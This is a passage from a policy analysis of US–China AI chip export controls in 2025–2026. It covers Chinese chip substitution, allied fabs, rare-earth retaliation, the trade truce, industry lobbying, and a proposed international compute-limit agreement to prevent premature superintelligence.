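Critics argue that export controls become obsolete sooner because they guarantee Chinese chipmakers a home market. A Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, and the revenue pays for better designs and more factories. The company's engineers also find faults in Huawei's software, which helps Huawei close one of its widest gaps with Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company has billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake, has often made this argument.

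Chinese chipmakers are doing well. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate the country's AI server market. Forecasts of Chinese suppliers' share range from about half of the high-end market in 2026 to 90 percent of the domestic AI accelerator market, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

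SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its profit nearly tripled from a year earlier, to $479 million. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, credits American sanctions with giving the company a captive AI market. But SMIC's profits are weak evidence about AI processors in particular. Its revenue set another record in the third quarter, and the AI-related products that grew faster than expected included controllers, specialty memory and power-management chips.

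Beijing has also protected its home market. In September 2025 it decided to block Chinese companies from using Nvidia processors, according to Asia Times. The United States had agreed weeks earlier to license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In November, Reuters reported an order requiring state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

Both sides can use this as evidence. Critics of the controls can say that they convinced Beijing it could never again depend on American chips, and that this damage can't be undone. Supporters can reply that Beijing would limit Nvidia's sales whatever Washington did, so lifting the controls would not take customers away from Huawei for long. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who think the shift to Chinese chips is irreversible whether the United States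 tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, substitution is now a weak reason to change the rules in either direction.

China also wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. Its "Made in China 2025" program, announced the next year, led to a target of meeting 70 percent of the country's chip needs by 2025. Huawei released its first Ascend AI chips in 2018 and 2019. According to Ahmad and Wagner's firm, SMIC was already shipping 7-nanometer chips in mid-2022, months before the first general controls. Some of this work followed earlier American restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, but the fund and the program came before them.

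These early efforts had limited success. In 2021 factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, met only about 17 percent of the country's demand for chips. China had money and ambition, but its companies could still buy better foreign products. That supports the critics, because it suggests that Chinese chipmakers lacked customers, among other things, and that the controls brought them some.

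But Huawei already sells more chips than it can comfortably make, so additional demand mostly raises prices until SMIC and CXMT can expand. They need more chipmaking machines to expand, and controls on those machines limit both the number and the quality of the chips China can make. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that argues for keeping the controls, emphasizes that a country needs both high-quality chips and very large volumes of them.

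The machine controls do not cover many of the tools for bonding layers of silicon together, which Huawei needs for its stacking plan. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The machine controls also give Chinese toolmakers a home market, just as chip controls do for Huawei, but a new lithography machine takes much longer to develop than a new chip.

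Export controls on chips have probably brought Huawei customers and useful experience sooner. As long as the controls on chipmaking machines hold, they limit how much Huawei can benefit from those gains. A government that restricted chips but not the machines would create demand for Chinese chips and leave China free to meet it.

### New factories in allied countries

Advanced chipmaking is also spreading to the United States and its allies. In 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion and said that about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity would eventually be there. Intel has begun making chips on its newest process in Arizona, and Samsung is building an advanced factory in Texas. In Japan, the government-backed company Rapidus made its first trial 2-nanometer transistors in July 2025 and aims to start volume production in 2027. TSMC's plant in Dresden, Germany,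 however, will make older kinds of chips, mainly for cars and industry.

These factories reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan but do little to help a buyer escape control. They still depend on ASML and on American and Japanese toolmakers, so the same governments can cut them off.

Which government can control a chip depends partly on where it is made. Taiwan's government could stop a chip from leaving a factory in Taiwan, but it has much less power over a chip made in Arizona. The US government can control shipments from Arizona as ordinary exports, without claiming authority over a foreign product. Taiwan will keep some influence over American-made AI chips for a while, because many have to go there for packaging. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will gain authority over advanced chipmaking, where it now has little.

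Control over advanced chips could weaken if more countries made them and their governments disagreed. A buyer refused by one country could try another, and a worldwide limit on production would need more governments to accept it. For now, this is less of a problem for the United States than it would be for any other country, because of its authority over the chipmaking machines. It would become a serious problem if a factory could run without those machines, and only China is making a real effort to build one.

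### When would AI chips be ordinary goods?

AI chips would be ordinary goods if several companies under rival governments could make good ones in large numbers without machines that any single government could withhold. That would take plentiful HBM and either a second source of EUV machines or another way to make competitive chips. This could begin around 2030 on the most hopeful Chinese timetable, but not until the late 2030s on the sceptical one. Export limits have so far loosened more slowly than in the 1990s, when the speed at which a computer needed an export license roughly doubled every year. The TPP limit for chips that China could hope to buy legally rose from 4,800 in October 2022 to 21,000 in January 2026, or by just under 60 percent a year.

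But China can get around some uses of chip controls without catching up with Nvidia. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, equivalent to less than 4 percent of Huawei's output for 2026. A run on Huawei chips would need more than that because the company's software is weaker, and Chinese developers have so far trained most of their best models on Nvidia chips. Still, China probably already makes enough chips to train a model above the American thresholds, and falling computing needs will make that easier every year. Concentrated chipmaking could therefore let the United States keep a large lead in total computing power into the 2030s, but the United States can no longer reliably keep China from reaching a particular level of AI capability.

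## Who can use the lever, and what does using it cost?

The United States is the only country that can unilaterally deny advanced AI chips to almost any buyer in the world. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could each interrupt production through companies under their authority.

These governments have joined American restrictions on China but have otherwise seldom used this power, and only in disputes unrelated to AI. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers bought largely from Japanese companies. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, after South Africa asked for talks.

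They also have reasons not to defy the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that depend on American machines. In August 2025 the US government withdrew its standing permission to equip those factories and later offered approvals that last only a year.

Almost any state could act against a social media platform. Nepal's yearly economic output is less than half of what Nvidia earned from data centers in one quarter of 2026. Yet in September 2025 its government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with it. The order helped set off protests, which were also about corruption, and police killed at least 19 people on the first day. Under this pressure, the government lifted the block within five days, and the prime minister resigned.

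### What can other governments do?

A government with no control over the chip supply can still block an AI service that its citizens use over the internet. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it four weeks later, with new privacy notices and an age check. But such an order can't stop a company in California from training a model, and it has little effect on people who have already downloaded one.

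The European Union is in the strongest position of these governments. AI companies want to sell to its 450 million people, so they have reason to accept the AI Act wherever they train their models. ASML and Zeiss are also in the EU, but member states issue their own export licenses, so the European Commission can't order ASML to stop selling.

India blocked TikTok in 2020, when the app had about 200 million Indian users, but the country has no comparable power over chips. It can subsidize computing, and by late 2025 a government program had arranged access to about 38,000 GPUs for researchers and start-ups. Most of those chips came from American companies, whose exports the US government can restrict.

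Brazil forced X to comply with its courts in 2024. Since November 2026, Brazilian companies have needed an American license to buy AI chips, while American companies building in Brazil do not need one. Brazil could refuse the American companies permits or electricity, but it would lose their investment.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises such countries to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded states, because American policy has become too unpredictable to rely on. That would make their access to AI more secure but give them little say over what American and Chinese developers build.

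### China's own chokepoints

China can retaliate by restricting supplies of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and many other products. Many countries, including Brazil, have deposits, but refining the metals is difficult and polluting. China had 91 percent of the world's refining capacity in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

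On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States announced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales to American buyers of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China also began to require export licenses for seven rare earths. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked rare-earth magnets. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China that month, and both sides relaxed some restrictions over the summer.

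The next round began with the "affiliates rule," which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on September 30, 2025. It extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). The rule combined their stakes, so it would cover a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another.

China announced much broader controls nine days later. They added five more rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that they also applied, for the first time, to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A foreign manufacturer could need a Chinese license if these materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of a product's value. China had in effect copied the American foreign direct product rule. It also said it would review sales for making advanced chips case by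 case.

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and each government agreed to suspend its new controls for a year. BIS suspended the affiliates rule from November 10. The United States had given up a national-security control, at least temporarily, to keep its supply of minerals, although American officials had long said they did not bargain over such controls.

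European carmakers suffered too. The affiliates rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, because its Chinese owner was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on the day BIS published the rule, citing fears that its technology would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China eased the block after the October summit, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The chips cost a few cents each and some use decades-old technology, but they were still a chokepoint because carmakers could not replace them quickly.

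### The truce in November 2026

The affiliates rule would have returned automatically on November 10, 2026, under the suspension order. Shortly before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule's return by two months. China did the same with its October controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and with its restrictions on 16 American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

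| Measure | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for US buyers | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for military buyers |
| China: licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| China: restrictions on 16 American organizations | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from November 10 |
| US: affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
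| China: five more rare earths and foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| US: remote-access rule | November 2026 | In force |

The United States issued the remote-access rule on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings.

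At their meeting, the two leaders agreed to maintain the truce but announced no breakthrough on chip controls or rare earths, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had also agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition."

American officials had expected China to wait until after the visit to respond to the new rule. On November 24, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). China was apparently not ready to break the truce over rented chips. But it can bring back most of these controls in January, and its licenses for seven rare earths already let it delay shipments to particular buyers.

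### Lobbying and bargaining at home

In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other embargoed countries. Nvidia lobbied hard against it and argued that it would restrict competition to solve a shortage that did not exist. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, reportedly supported it.

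Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators in early December, and within days congressional negotiators left the act out of the final bill. Nvidia's lobbying may not have been decisive, because White House officials also opposed the act. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales includes a milder version of the act's main idea, as it requires that exports to China not delay American orders.

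In August 2025, the government also agreed to receive 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain Chinese sales. The agreement raised legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for license applications. For the H200, the administration relied instead on the 25 percent tariff collected when the chips enter the United States for testing. That tariff would raise $2.5 billion on $10 billion of chips.

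Charging a tariff on chip sales to China weakens the security argument for the export controls. If a chip is too dangerous to sell, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it safer. The tariff also gives the government a reason to allow more sales, because it earns money from each one. A defender could reply that the H200 is an older chip and that the tariff discourages sales.

Officials also disagree with one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for the remote-access rule while the Commerce Department resisted it, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. In a meeting that November, Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over his department's reluctance to act against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting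 Nvidia chips. Trump defended the delay, saying earlier action could have caused a "blow-up with China."

That remark suggests the trade truce affected enforcement as well as the rules. Reuters reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies in the 18 months before the administration replaced the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Marketplace, expects Trump to sign almost anything attached to the defense bill because he wants the military spending. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues that lawmakers should keep the chip measures out of the bill to avoid harming the industry.

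### The industry's case

Chipmakers argue that export controls reduce their sales and leave them less to spend on research. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found some support for this in 2024. They studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls and estimated that these suppliers had together lost $130 billion in stock-market value. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

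The argument has become weaker for Nvidia. In 2025 Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, but by 2026 Nvidia was earning twice that from data centers in a single quarter. During a memory shortage, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it doesn't sell in China. Companies that make chipmaking machines have more to lose. Applied Materials, for example, got about 30 percent of its revenue from China in its 2025 fiscal year.

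The industry also argues that controls reduce the United States' influence over global standards. Developers around the world write software for Nvidia's chips, which makes it convenient for others to buy the same chips. If Chinese developers have to write for Huawei's chips, their popular open-weight models may run best on Huawei's hardware, and other countries may then buy those chips. This could happen over a decade, but Huawei can't yet make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so it has few to export.

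Frequent policy changes also make long-term planning harder. Chatham House points out that companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to work around American rules that one administration tightens and the next relaxes. BIS can change a license policy in a day, even when a company is partway through the years it takes to build a factory.

### Has the lever served AI safety?

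The United States has used export controls mainly to compete with China. Weeks before the first general chip controls in October 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for military and civilian frontier AI.

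The export rules reflect the same priority. An American developer that does no safety testing can buy as many chips as it can afford, while a careful developer in Shanghai needs a license for even a few of the best ones. Supporters sometimes answer that a large lead would give American companies time to be cautious. The companies could use their lead that way, but no export rule requires them to.

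Some supporters also see the controls as preparation for safety rules. A government that wants to limit dangerous training runs has to know where chips are, who rents them and how to add up the computing power of linked data centers. The controls have pushed officials and companies to work on all three. Because of smuggling, Nvidia required some foreign customers to use its tracking software, and a safety regulator could use the same software. But the work has concentrated on chips abroad, and most AI computing is in the United States.

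Critics reply that the controls make cooperation harder. An agreement on AI safety would need China to declare its chips and admit inspectors. The controls give Chinese companies reasons to hide chips, and they encourage China to build a supply chain that outsiders can't track. The owners of smuggled chips would be especially reluctant to declare them. Chinese officials could also suspect that an inspection system built on American tracking tools was meant for spying.

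Recent diplomacy gives some evidence to both sides of the argument. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Chip controls therefore haven't prevented talks. But neither government has publicly accepted a limit on its AI development, so it is still unclear whether the two could cooperate on anything that required sacrifices.

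### A proposal for joint control

The most detailed plan for using the lever jointly is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett, whose work on the window for halting AI appears above. They want to halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task, because they believe that developers don't know how to control such a system and that it could cause human extinction.

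The agreement would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China form a coalition and run it through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. They press every other country to join.
2. The coalition bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need its approval and monitoring, while smaller ones are free.
3. Governments find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, informants and intelligence work. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place has to move them to a monitored facility.
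4. Inspectors track new chips from the factories, which is feasible because so few companies make them.
5. Inspectors at the monitored facilities check that the chips are running existing models and not training forbidden ones. Tamper-resistant features on the chips could later replace some inspections.
6. Members ban research that would make general AI models more capable or make cheating easier to hide. They check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.
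7. Members deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stay outside. They respond to violations with sanctions at first, and with stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions fail.

These limits are very strict. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. About 325 H100s could reach it in 90 days, and training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the ceiling allows. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

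The 16-chip limit fits the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP reasonably well, since 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach it. But they would pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so a small group could carry out some runs that required approval without anyone noticing.

The research ban is the most intrusive part, and Scher and colleagues include it because of the same arithmetic. If training became three times as efficient every year, after three years those 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ run in about ten weeks. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it wrong in any case. They think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

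Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet want such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen show how far away an agreement is. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he would not allow strong regulation to control superintelligence.

Even a signed agreement might not last. Because the data centers would remain, a country that withdrew could start a large training run almost immediately and finish it within weeks. Destroying the chips would give other countries more time to react, but it would end the harmless uses that the agreement is meant to protect. Sanctions might deter a small country but would be much less likely to stop the United States or China, which would be enforcing the agreement against each other. The agreement might have to hold for decades, but in November 2026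 the same two governments could extend a trade truce by only two months.

### Who would control the computing?

Scher and colleagues also admit that a government could abuse a system that gathers chips in a few places and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. That reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for others the agreement would create real surveillance powers to prevent a distant danger.

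Export controls already favor the few American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. If competitors in Malaysia or Brazil can't get licenses for chips, their customers will probably rent from Amazon or Microsoft. This makes regulation easier, since the US government has fewer companies to supervise, but it also makes everyone else more dependent on those companies and on that government.

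Europeans saw a small example of such dependence in 2025. After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, the Associated Press reported. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software.

Governments could reduce this dependence by funding public data centers, or by requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables a foreign customer's chips. But if many more countries owned large clusters, inspectors would have more places to check, and if several governments had to approve an emergency shutdown, one of them could block it. The proposed agreement does little for countries outside the council. India and Brazil would have to open every cluster of more than 16 H100s to inspection, while only the United States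 and China would have a vote at first.
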